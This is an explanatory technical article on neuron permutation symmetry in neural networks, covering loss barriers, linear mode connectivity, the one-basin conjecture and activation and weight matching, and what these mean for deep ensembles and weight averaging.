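# Neuron permutation symmetry and activation renormalisation: whether independently trained networks share one basin, and what follows for ensembles

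## Background: basins, barriers and three kinds of ensemble

Neuron permutation symmetry means that swapping two neurons in the same layer of an artificial neural network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. When the same network is trained twice from different random starting points, the two results are usually about equally accurate, but averaging their corresponding weights often produces a network that is no better than guessing. Much of this incompatibility disappears when the neurons of one network are reordered to match the other's before averaging, and the averaged network is then repaired by activation renormalisation, which rescales the signals that pass between its layers.

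The standard explanation for why ensembles of separately trained networks work so well is that the networks are in different basins. This explanation needs to be re-examined if the networks only appear to be in different basins, which depends on how much of the barrier between them disappears when their neurons are permuted and their activations renormalised.

### Networks, seeds and the loss surface

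The simplest kind of network, the multi-layer perceptron, is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $z_\ell$ from the layer before it, multiplies the list by a matrix of weights $W_\ell$, adds a list of offsets $b_\ell$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry separately:

$$z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each entry of the result is the activation of one neuron. The first list is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last contains a score for each possible label. All the weights and offsets form one list $\theta$, which is a point in *weight space*. This space has one dimension for every number in the list, so the image classifiers in this literature have weight spaces with hundreds of thousands or millions of dimensions.

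The loss $L(\theta)$ is a number that measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on some set of data. Every point in weight space has a loss, so researchers picture a surface with hills and valleys, and training moves the weights downhill on it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of training examples, finds the direction in weight space that reduces the loss on that batch fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and moves on to the next batch. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and one pass through all the data is an epoch.

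The starting weights and the order of the training examples are both random in this procedure. Image classifiers usually also get randomly cropped and flipped pictures. The random seed controls all of this. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) varied the starting weights and the data order separately and found that each made the final networks' predictions differ, with the starting weights having the larger effect. "Independently trained" normally means that the networks differ in both starting weights and data order.

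### The loss barrier

Take two trained networks, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and draw a straight line between them in weight space. Every point on the line, $\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is itself a network, and $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives the midpoint network, whose weights are the plain average. The loss barrier measures how much worse things get along the way. In 2021 Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, defined it as

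$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \sup_{\alpha}\Big\{ L\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \big[\alpha L(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big] \Big\}$$

where "sup" means the largest value anywhere on the line. The square bracket is the loss one would see if it changed in steady proportion from one endpoint to the other. The barrier is the largest rise above that ramp. It can't be negative, because the difference is zero at both ends.

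An earlier version, from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtracts the plain mean of the two endpoint losses instead:

$$B_{\text{mean}}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \sup_{\alpha} L\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \tfrac12\big[L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)\big]$$

If the two endpoints have equal losses, the formulas agree. Suppose instead that $L(\theta_1) = 0.2$, $L(\theta_2) = 0.6$, and the loss rises linearly between them. The weighted formula gives a barrier of 0. The plain-mean formula gives 0.2, because the highest loss on the line is 0.6 (at $\theta_2$) and the mean is 0.4. The plain-mean barrier is always at least half the gap between the endpoint losses, even when the loss has no hump. Entezari and colleagues changed the definition for this reason. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*,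 kept the plain mean but stated it only for networks whose losses are about equal.

In practice the choice matters less than the example suggests. The two baselines are equal at the midpoint, and Entezari and colleagues found that the barrier measured there was within $10^{-4}$ of the value from searching the whole line, so they report the midpoint value. Where the two versions differ, the weighted one is more reliable.

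Two networks are *linearly mode connected* when the barrier between them is close to zero. (A "mode" is a solution found by training.) *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Frankle and colleagues with the term. Their threshold for "close to zero" was 2 percentage points of classification error, measured at 30 evenly spaced points on the line. They chose this margin to allow for noise and to match the small rises in error that other groups had accepted along curved paths.

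A *basin* is a region of weight space in which straight lines between good solutions stay at low loss. Entezari and colleagues treat two solutions as lying in the same basin if there is no barrier between them. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) describes the basin as the approximately convex region of low loss around a solution, where a convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. These definitions differ because the barrier test only compares pairs. Even if there is no barrier between A and B or between B and C, there may be one between A and C, and then no convex region of low loss contains all three. This working definition is therefore good enough for sorting pairs of networks, but looser than the word "basin" suggests.

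### Curved paths, straight paths and shared beginnings

We require straight paths because two groups found in 2018, at about the same time, that curved paths connect nearly any two trained networks.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different starting weights and joined them by a path with a single bend. They trained the bend by repeatedly picking a random position on the path, computing the loss of the network there, and moving the bend to lower that loss. Loss and test error were nearly constant along the resulting path. Along the straight line between the networks, error rose sharply. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 90% in the middle of the line for VGG-16, an older image classifier, which is the same as random guessing. For two residual networks,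 a newer design with shortcut connections between layers, the worst errors were 80% and 66%.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry to find low-loss paths between trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions, moved each one downhill at right angles to the chain, and added more wherever the loss still rose. They connected ten solutions for each architecture. For the deep architectures, classification error along the paths rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The connected solutions still made different errors. For the deep residual networks, the sets of test images that two solutions misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. Draxler and colleagues concluded that such solutions are better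 pictured as points on one connected low-loss surface than as the bottoms of separate valleys. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended this work from paths to volumes of low loss that join many independently trained networks.

These results would suggest that there is only one basin if "basin" meant a connected region of low loss. The straight-line test is much stricter, and it is the one that matters for averaging weights, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

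Networks along a low-loss path can still differ enough in their predictions to be useful in an ensemble. Garipov and colleagues tested this with a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network further along the path. When the second network was at least about 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as the two independently trained endpoints combined, even though the loss had hardly changed.

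Independently trained networks fail the straight-line test. Frankle and colleagues tested how much two runs must share to pass it. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, trained both to the end with different data orders and random crops, and measured the barrier between the results. With $k = 0$, the copies share only their starting weights. They passed the test only when the network was a small one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In every other case, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing.

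Copies of a network that shared the early part of training before splitting did end up linearly connected. For ResNet-20, a small residual network with about 274,000 weights, 2,000 shared steps, or 3% of training, were enough. VGG-16 needed 1.5%. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, ResNet-50 needed 20% and Inception-v3, a network of another design, needed 16%.

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so the effect might come from shorter training rather than a shared beginning. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving the copies a full-length training run after the split, whatever the value of $k$. The barriers looked the same, which is fairly convincing evidence against the shorter-training explanation for those two networks.

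The experiment also shows that whether two copies of a network share a basin can depend on whether error is measured on the training set or the test set. The ImageNet figures are for test error. On training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any splitting point tested.

### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

There are two ways to turn several trained networks into one classifier, and they place very different demands on the members. One can run all $M$ networks on the same input and average their outputs, or average the weights first and run the single network that results:

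$$\bar f(x) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_{\theta_i}(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad f_{\bar\theta}(x),\quad \bar\theta = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i$$

A *deep ensemble*, the simplest case of the first, averages the predictions of several networks that have the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights and batch orders. Lion and colleagues give typical accuracies for five ResNet-20 networks. On CIFAR-10, the members average 93.0% and the ensemble reaches 94.4%. Ensembling raises accuracy from 73.4% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 55.4% to 62.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset.

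They also mixed the weights of the same five networks in random proportions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 72 percentage points on average, to around 21%, where guessing would score 10%. On CIFAR-100, it fell by about 68 points.

The first method is indifferent to where the members sit in weight space, because it never mixes their weights. There is even a small guarantee. Suppose each network puts probability $p_i$ on the correct label and the ensemble averages those probabilities. Then

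$$-\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_i p_i\Big) \le \frac1M\sum_i -\log p_i$$

since $-\log$ is a convex function. The left side is the ensemble's usual classification loss and the right side is the average loss of its members, so the ensemble is never worse than its average member by this measure. If all the members give the same probability, the two sides are equal and the ensemble gains nothing. The gain comes entirely from disagreement.

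No such guarantee exists for averaged weights. The averaged network is a new point on the loss surface. For two members it is the midpoint network, and the barrier measures its excess loss. This network is also good if the members share a basin but probably bad if they don't, so only weight averaging needs a shared basin. Weight averaging is still attractive because the result takes no more resources to run than a single network. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, an ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times the computation, memory and storage of one. Ensembles commonly have five members, and the returns diminish beyond that.

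### Local, semi-local and global ensembles

Training five networks from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed many ways to get several ensemble members from one run. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) sorts ensembling methods into three groups by how much of the loss surface they cover.

*Local* methods train one network and then collect further members from the basin around it. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weight vectors that a run passes through late in training, then draws new networks from that distribution. Fast geometric ensembling, which Garipov and colleagues built on their curved-path result, starts after about 80% of a normal training budget. It raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two to four epochs and saves a copy of the network each time the rate is at its lowest.

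*Semi-local* methods try to visit several basins in a single run. Snapshot ensembles also cycle the learning rate, but they do so from the start of training and with cycles of 20 to 40 epochs. The high rate at the start of each cycle should move the network out of its current basin, and the falling rate should let it settle in another. On one 164-layer residual network, Garipov and colleagues measured a distance in weight space of about 40 between successive snapshots, compared with about 7 for their own method.

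*Global* methods train every member independently, and the deep ensemble is the standard example.

The lines between the groups are not sharp. Sadrtdinov and colleagues say that fast geometric ensembling and snapshot ensembles can each be local or semi-local, depending on the settings. This makes sense, since the two methods differ mainly in the length and height of their cycles. One can also combine the groups by starting several independent runs and sampling locally around each.

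Global ensembles are usually considered the best of the three, and Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) provide much of the evidence in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They scored each method by the number of independently trained networks that would do equally well in an ensemble. Many popular methods averaged dozens of members but matched only a handful of independent ones. Snapshot ensembles came closest to deep ensembles, ahead of fast geometric ensembling and SWAG.

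This comparison fixes the number of members, which is appropriate if running the ensemble takes most of the compute. The ranking can change if training time is fixed instead. Garipov and colleagues found that fast geometric ensembling beat independent training on CIFAR-100 for every training time they tried, though not always on CIFAR-10. Their tests with longer training times do not purely compare local with global ensembles, because they restarted fast geometric ensembling from new random weights two or three times and pooled the results.

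The usual reason for preferring global ensembles comes from Fort and colleagues. They argue that different starting weights lead to different modes, and that members from different modes disagree more than members sampled around one solution. A footnote in their paper defines a mode as a distinct *function*, because different weights can encode the same function. Later accounts tend to omit this definition. The 2026 survey, for example, describes seeds as converging to modes separated by high-loss barriers, with each member sampling a different basin, and so distinguishes modes by their position in weight space rather than by their behaviour.

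Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most SGD solutions of a wide enough network fall into one basin after a suitable reordering of their neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues later reduced the barrier between two independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 to zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that adding the renormalisation step from *REPAIR* (2022) blurs the boundary between local and global methods, but they think the groups are still easy to distinguish in practice by how diverse their members are.

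Suppose we reorder the neurons in four of the five networks in a deep ensemble, and this removes every barrier among the five. The reordering doesn't change any predictions, so the ensemble is exactly as good as before. But all five networks are now in a single basin, which makes them a local ensemble by definition. If the basins that different seeds reach are reordered copies of one basin, what distinguishes a local ensemble from a global one?

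## Why reordering neurons changes nothing, and the one-basin conjecture

Reordering a network's neurons leaves its function exactly the same, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The one-basin conjecture is that little else separates the solutions that training finds from different seeds, so those solutions lie in reordered copies of one basin.

### The algebra of reordering

Take a network with one hidden layer:

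$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$$

Row $i$ of $W_1$ and entry $i$ of $b_1$ belong to hidden neuron $i$. Column $i$ of $W_2$ holds the weights that carry its activation onwards. To reorder the neurons we need a permutation matrix $P$, a square matrix with a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $P$ on the left shuffles rows, and multiplying by its transpose $P^\top$ on the right shuffles columns in the same way. The reordered network has the weights

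$$W_1 \to PW_1,\qquad b_1 \to Pb_1,\qquad W_2 \to W_2P^\top$$

and it computes

$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2 = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = f(x)$$

The first equality holds because $\sigma$ applies the same function to every entry separately, so we can shuffle before or after it and get the same result. The second holds because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, so the outgoing weights undo the shuffle. Neither equality depends on the data, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

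In a deep network, every hidden layer can have its own permutation $P_\ell$. The weights between two layers then need a shuffle on both sides:

$$W_\ell' = P_\ell W_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top,\qquad b_\ell' = P_\ell b_\ell$$

The right-hand factor undoes the previous layer's permutation, and the left-hand factor applies the new one. Each layer's activations are then $P_\ell z_{\ell+1}$, the old activations in a new order. At the input and the output, $P$ must be the identity because the order of the pixels and labels is fixed. In a convolutional network, the same argument applies to whole channels. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the symmetry in 1990, long before researchers studied its effect on weight averaging.

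A layer of $h$ neurons has $h!$ possible orders, and the counts for different layers multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues give about $10^{3498}$ reorderings for an MLP with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, though they round each layer's exponent down and the full product is about $4\times10^{3499}$. For ResNet50 they give $10^{55109}$, which is too high because they count a separate order for every convolutional layer. A shortcut connection adds the output of one block to the output of an earlier one, channel by channel, so all the layers that feed the same shortcut must share an order. Counting each of these groups once leaves about $10^{25638}$. The observable universe has about $10^{82}$ atoms, so trying every reordering is infeasible with either count.

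### A barrier between two copies of one function

The reordered copies are different points in weight space, and there can be a barrier between them. The smallest example has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Give the hidden neurons the weights $(1,-1)$ and the output the weights $(1,-1)$, with no offsets. Then

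$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

The first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Swapping them gives hidden weights $(-1,1)$ and output weights $(-1,1)$, and the network still computes $x$. Averaging the weights of the two networks makes all four weights zero, so the output is 0 for every input.

At position $\alpha$ on the line between the two networks, the hidden weights and the output weights are both $(t,-t)$ with $t = 2\alpha-1$, and the output is $t^2x$. Suppose the task is to reproduce $x$, the loss is the squared error, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The loss is then $(1-t^2)^2$, which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, where the network outputs 0 for every input. So two networks that agree on every input have a barrier of 1 between them. If we swap the second network's neurons back, the endpoints coincide and the barrier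 disappears.

A similar argument rules out a convex loss surface for any task that needs more than one neuron per layer. If the loss were convex, the average of all the reordered copies of a solution would be at least as good as the solution. But in that average all the neurons in a layer have the same weights, so the layer can do no more than a single neuron could. "One basin" therefore has to mean one basin after choosing an order for each network's neurons.

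A network's starting weights are usually independent random draws, so every ordering of a given start is equally probable. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that gradient training preserves the order. If we shuffle the neurons at the start and use the same batches, the run ends at the same solution with its neurons shuffled in the same way. Every ordering of a given solution is therefore equally likely, and two independent runs have almost no chance of ordering their neurons the same way.

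### Why the conjecture leaves out rescaling

ReLU networks have a second symmetry. For any $c > 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. According to a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on along exactly the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have others.

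Rescaling can also cause barriers. A neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and so does one with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of ¼. Averaging their weights gives a neuron with weights of 2.5 and 0.625, whose output is 56% too large.

Entezari and colleagues left rescaling out of their conjecture because earlier work had found that SGD drifts towards solutions whose weights are balanced between layers. Two runs should therefore arrive at roughly the same scaling without being adjusted. This is a reasonable argument for studying reordering first, but the balance is only a tendency, and some mismatch in scale could remain between individual neurons.

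### The conjecture

Informally, Entezari and colleagues conjecture that most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members can all be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. For the formal version, write $P(\theta,\pi)$ for the weights $\theta$ after a reordering $\pi$, and $B$ for the loss barrier. There is some width $h$ such that every network at least that wide has a set of solutions $S$, and a function $Q$ that assigns a reordering to each solution, with

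$$B\big(P(\theta_1,Q(\theta_1)),\,\theta_2\big) \approx 0 \quad\text{for all } \theta_1,\theta_2 \in S$$

and an SGD solution lies in $S$ with high probability. The formula reorders only one of the two networks, whereas the informal version reorders both, and according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) the evidence supports only a weaker claim, in which each pair gets a reordering of its own.

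This conjecture is very hard to refute. It leaves the width $h$ open, so barriers between narrow networks don't count against it. If a search finds no good reordering between wide networks, the search may have missed one. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for any realistically wide network.

The restriction to SGD solutions is also essential. Ainsworth and colleagues show this with two hand-built networks, each with two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons. The task is to pick out the points of a square where $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. One network tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both compute $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ everywhere on the square and classify perfectly, yet none of the four possible reorderings makes them linearly connected. The architecture allows such pairs, so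 if the conjecture is true, SGD must rarely produce them.

For ensembles, it also matters how much the solutions in $S$ differ as functions. They could be copies of a single function, or different functions that share a basin once their neurons are reordered. In their conference slides, Entezari and colleagues say that making an ensemble by averaging weights requires solutions that are functionally diverse and in one basin. But in the paper's discussion, they also consider that all basins might be "basically the same function", in which case there would be no need to search more than one.

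### A theorem for one wide layer

Entezari and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for untrained networks with one hidden layer, $f_{v,U}(x) = v^\top\sigma(Ux)$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU and there are $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden neurons. Draw two such networks at random, with every entry of $U$ and $U'$ uniform on $[-1/\sqrt d,\,1/\sqrt d]$ and every entry of $v$ and $v'$ uniform on $[-1/\sqrt h,\,1/\sqrt h]$. Take any input $x$ of length $\sqrt d$. With high probability, some reordering turns the second network into $(v'',U'')$ such that

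$$\Big|f_{\alpha v+(1-\alpha)v'',\;\alpha U+(1-\alpha)U''}(x) - \alpha f_{v,U}(x) - (1-\alpha)f_{v',U'}(x)\Big| = \tilde O\big(h^{-\frac{1}{2d+4}}\big)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

Each hidden neuron has $d$ incoming weights, so the proof treats it as a point in a $d$-dimensional cube and divides the cube into small cells. If $h$ is large enough, the two networks have nearly the same number of neurons in each cell, so we can pair them off cell by cell and pair the few left over arbitrarily. Neurons paired within a cell have similar incoming weights, so their activations barely change as we move along the line between the networks. The outgoing weights don't have to match, because when the hidden activations are nearly constant, mixing the outgoing weights mixes the outputs.

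This bound is stronger than a low barrier because it compares the output of the network with averaged weights to the average of the two networks' outputs, which is what an ensemble computes. In this setting, averaging the weights after reordering gives the same predictions as the ensemble in the limit of large width. If the loss is a convex function of the output, the barrier also vanishes in that limit.

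But the bound shrinks slowly as the networks get wider. With $d=2$, halving it takes $2^8 = 256$ times as many neurons. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the exponent is $-1/1572$, and halving the bound takes $2^{1572}$, or about $10^{473}$, times as many. This is because the number of cells grows exponentially with $d$, and each cell needs neurons of its own. So the theorem gives no useful guarantee for MNIST at any width anyone could build.

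It also covers one input at a time and random weights, while the conjecture is about trained networks. Entezari and colleagues thought a more involved proof might cover the neural tangent kernel regime, the limit of very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training, but left this for future work. Later theory does deal with learning. For example, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) analyses two-layer ReLU networks in a setting where one network learns from another.

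### Barriers and the search for reorderings

Most of the support for the conjecture in 2021 came from experiments with more than 3,000 trained networks. Entezari and colleagues first measured the barriers between independent runs without reordering any neurons. They used MNIST, the two CIFAR datasets and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives their barriers on the training set. The MLP has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and the shallow CNN has two convolutional layers of 1,024 channels.

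| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Shallow CNN | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

These are rises in classification error, so a value of about 0.9 with ten classes, or 0.99 with a hundred, means that the midpoint network performs at chance. For the two shallow networks, the barrier rises with the test error and is higher on harder tasks. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 break this pattern, with the lowest test errors on every dataset but mostly far higher barriers.

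Depth is probably the reason. When Entezari and colleagues added layers to the MLP or the shallow CNN and kept the width at 1,024, the barrier rose quickly. When they widened a one-layer MLP from 8 neurons to 32,768, the barrier first rose, peaked at about the size where the network could just fit its training data, and then fell. The shallow CNN behaved similarly, with a later peak. Widening VGG-16 and ResNet-18 made no difference to the barrier. Replacing up to 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones raised the MLP's barriers only a little.

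They then looked for reorderings that would remove the barriers. Trying every order is feasible for a single layer of up to 16 neurons (16 neurons have about $2\times10^{13}$ orders). For larger networks they used simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps neurons at random and keeps the new order if the averaged network's training error falls. It also keeps some harmful swaps, but fewer as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck early. A search of 50,000 steps took 10,000 seconds (almost three hours) on one GPU.

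Annealing barely lowered the barriers when applied to five networks at once, but it did much better with two. For MLPs with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, it brought the barrier close to zero at every width, and it clearly lowered barriers on SVHN as well. It helped little with deeper networks and failed completely on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. More computation improved the results. For a 16-neuron MLP on MNIST, the barrier was 0.47 after 10 steps, 0.19 after 1,000 and 0.055 after 50,000, and it was still falling.

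There was some direct evidence that a good reordering exists for the shallow networks, but none for the deep ones. For the deep networks, there was no way to tell whether the conjecture was false or the search had missed a good reordering.

### Independent runs against shuffled copies

Entezari and colleagues tried to get around this with an indirect test. They made copies of one trained network with randomly reordered neurons, and compared the barriers between these copies with those between independent runs. The conjecture is true of the copies, because undoing the shuffle removes every barrier. They argued that if independent runs behave like the copies, the conjecture should be true of independent runs too. The two sets of barriers were very similar across architectures, datasets, widths and depths, and remained similar after annealing.

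Similar barriers don't establish the conjecture, however. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same result would appear if there were several families of solutions, with barriers both within and between them. Suppose half of all runs ended in family A and half in family B, and no reordering could connect an A to a B. Two shuffled copies of an A network would have a barrier between them because their neurons are in different orders, while an A and a B would have one because their neurons do different things. The second barrier need not be noticeably larger than the first.

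For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the error barrier is close to its maximum. The network midway between two shuffled copies performs at about chance, and error rarely gets much worse than that. Two networks with nothing in common would also pass this test, so the agreement for deep networks is very weak evidence for the one-basin conjecture.

The shallow networks are a better test because their barriers are well below this ceiling and vary with width. In these networks, scrambling the neuron order is enough by itself to produce barriers as large as those between independent runs, so no second cause is needed to explain their size. But this doesn't show that the barriers would disappear if the neurons were in the right order.

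The comparison is more useful as a check on the search. A perfect reordering of the shuffled copies always exists, but annealing couldn't find it for the deep networks. Annealing's failure on independent deep networks is therefore no evidence against the conjecture. A much faster matching method from Ainsworth and colleagues recovered a known shuffle exactly in a handful of trials, although exact copies should be easier to match than two different solutions.

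Independent runs also differ from shuffled copies in their predictions, which the barriers don't measure. Shuffled copies make identical predictions, so an ensemble of them gains nothing. Deep ensembles, which combine independent runs, are more accurate than their members, so those runs can't all be reordered copies of one network. The conjecture can only be right if networks that compute different functions can share a basin once reordered.

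### Networks without the symmetry

One can also test the conjecture without any search, by removing the symmetry before training. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) fixed some of the weights into each neuron at random values and trained only the rest. Every neuron in a layer had a different pattern of fixed weights, so the neurons were no longer interchangeable. Two runs used the same fixed weights but were otherwise independent.

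Lim and colleagues found that these networks interpolated well, sometimes perfectly, without any alignment. This held for MLPs on MNIST, ResNets of eight times the usual width on CIFAR-10, and a graph neural network, which works on linked data. The barriers were lower than those between ordinary networks aligned with the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues.

This is what we would expect if neuron order were the main obstacle, but the experiment changes more than the symmetry. Lim and colleagues found that the fixed weights had to be much larger than the trained ones, with a typical size of 1 against about 0.03. Two runs therefore share large weights from the start, which might connect them for reasons that have little to do with neuron order. Lim and colleagues' other design, which removes the symmetry by changing the nonlinear function, lowered the barriers less than aligning ordinary networks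 did.

Bürgin and colleagues offer an explanation for such partial successes. Neurons that are formally different can still be nearly interchangeable on the data the network receives. For example, a neuron with no trainable connection to one pixel can often get the same information from strongly correlated neighbouring pixels. Two runs can therefore still assign the same feature to different neurons.

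The most direct evidence is a reordering that removes the barrier between ordinary, independently trained deep networks, like the one Ainsworth and colleagues found for ResNets. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that this result was limited to networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual with layer normalisation, which standardises the activations separately for each input. Later work extended it to networks with batch normalisation, which standardises them across a batch, to networks with no normalisation, and eventually to transformers.

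## How the neurons of two networks are matched

Simulated annealing evaluated every swap of neurons by the error of the averaged network, which was slow and failed on deep networks. Faster methods first match the neurons of the two networks, then average the weights. They compare neurons by their activations or weights, or learn an order of the neurons from the loss of the midpoint network. Below, network A stays fixed and the matching reorders network B.

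### Matching activations

If two neurons respond in the same way to the same inputs, they probably detect the same feature. Activation matching pairs neurons on this basis, one layer at a time:

1. Run both networks on the same $n$ inputs. Record the layer's activations in two matrices, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input.
2. Compute the similarity matrix $S = Z_AZ_B^\top$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is large if neuron $i$ of A and neuron $j$ of B are strongly active on the same inputs.
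3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and write it as a permutation matrix $P$.
4. Reorder B's neurons with $P$, along with the weights into and out of the layer.

Ainsworth and colleagues derive this from least squares. They look for the $P$ that brings B's activations as close as possible to A's. For a single input with activations $z_A$ and $z_B$, the squared distance is

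$$\|z_A - Pz_B\|^2 = \|z_A\|^2 + \|z_B\|^2 - 2\,z_A\cdot Pz_B$$

Reordering a list doesn't change its Euclidean length, so only the last term depends on $P$. Summed over all inputs, that term equals minus twice the total similarity of the chosen pairs. The closest reordering is therefore the one whose pairs have the highest total similarity.

Step 3 is a linear assignment problem. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the similarities are

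| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **A3** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A greedy method takes the largest entry first, 0.9, and pairs A1 with B1. The largest remaining entry is 0.4, so it pairs A3 with B3, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.1. The total is 1.4. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0. The greedy method gains 0.1 on A1 but loses 0.7 on A2, because A2's only good match, B1, is already paired with A1.

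We can prove that 2.0 is the maximum without listing all six pairings. We give the rows the numbers 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the columns 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Every entry in the table is at most the sum of its row number and its column number. A complete pairing uses each row and each column once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all six numbers, which is 2.0. The Hungarian algorithm, the standard method for this problem, adjusts numbers like these until their sum equals the total of a complete pairing, which proves that the pairing is optimal. Its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons, so it can find the exact optimum for layers with thousands of neurons.

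Each layer is matched independently of the others, which takes solving only one assignment problem per layer. One pass over the training data supplies all the activations, and a partial pass is often enough. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried using correlations instead of raw products and found that they worked equally well.

### Matching weights

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of B that brings its weights closest to A's. By the same expansion of the square, this is the reordering with the largest dot product between the two weight vectors. For a network with $L$ weight matrices, the quantity to maximise is

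$$\langle W_1^A,\,P_1W_1^B\rangle + \langle W_2^A,\,P_2W_2^BP_1^\top\rangle + \dots + \langle W_L^A,\,W_L^BP_{L-1}^\top\rangle$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies the corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the results.

Each permutation appears in two terms, because the order of a hidden layer's neurons affects both the weights into the layer and the weights out of it. With one hidden layer, the only permutation is $P_1$, and finding it is a linear assignment problem. With two or more hidden layers, some terms contain the product of two unknown permutations. The best order for one layer then depends on the order of the neighbouring layers, so the layers can't be solved independently.

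Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this coupled problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, a known NP-hard problem in which a single permutation reorders both the rows and the columns of a matrix $C$ to match another matrix $D$. They add a large multiple of the identity matrix to $C$ and subtract the same multiple from $D$. Solutions with different row and column permutations then score too badly to be optimal, so the best solution uses the same permutation for both. An efficient method for matching weights would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment problem efficiently.

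So they settle for an approximation. If every permutation except $P_\ell$ is held fixed, the problem becomes a linear assignment again, with the similarity matrix

$$C_\ell = W_\ell^AP_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^B)^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^B$$

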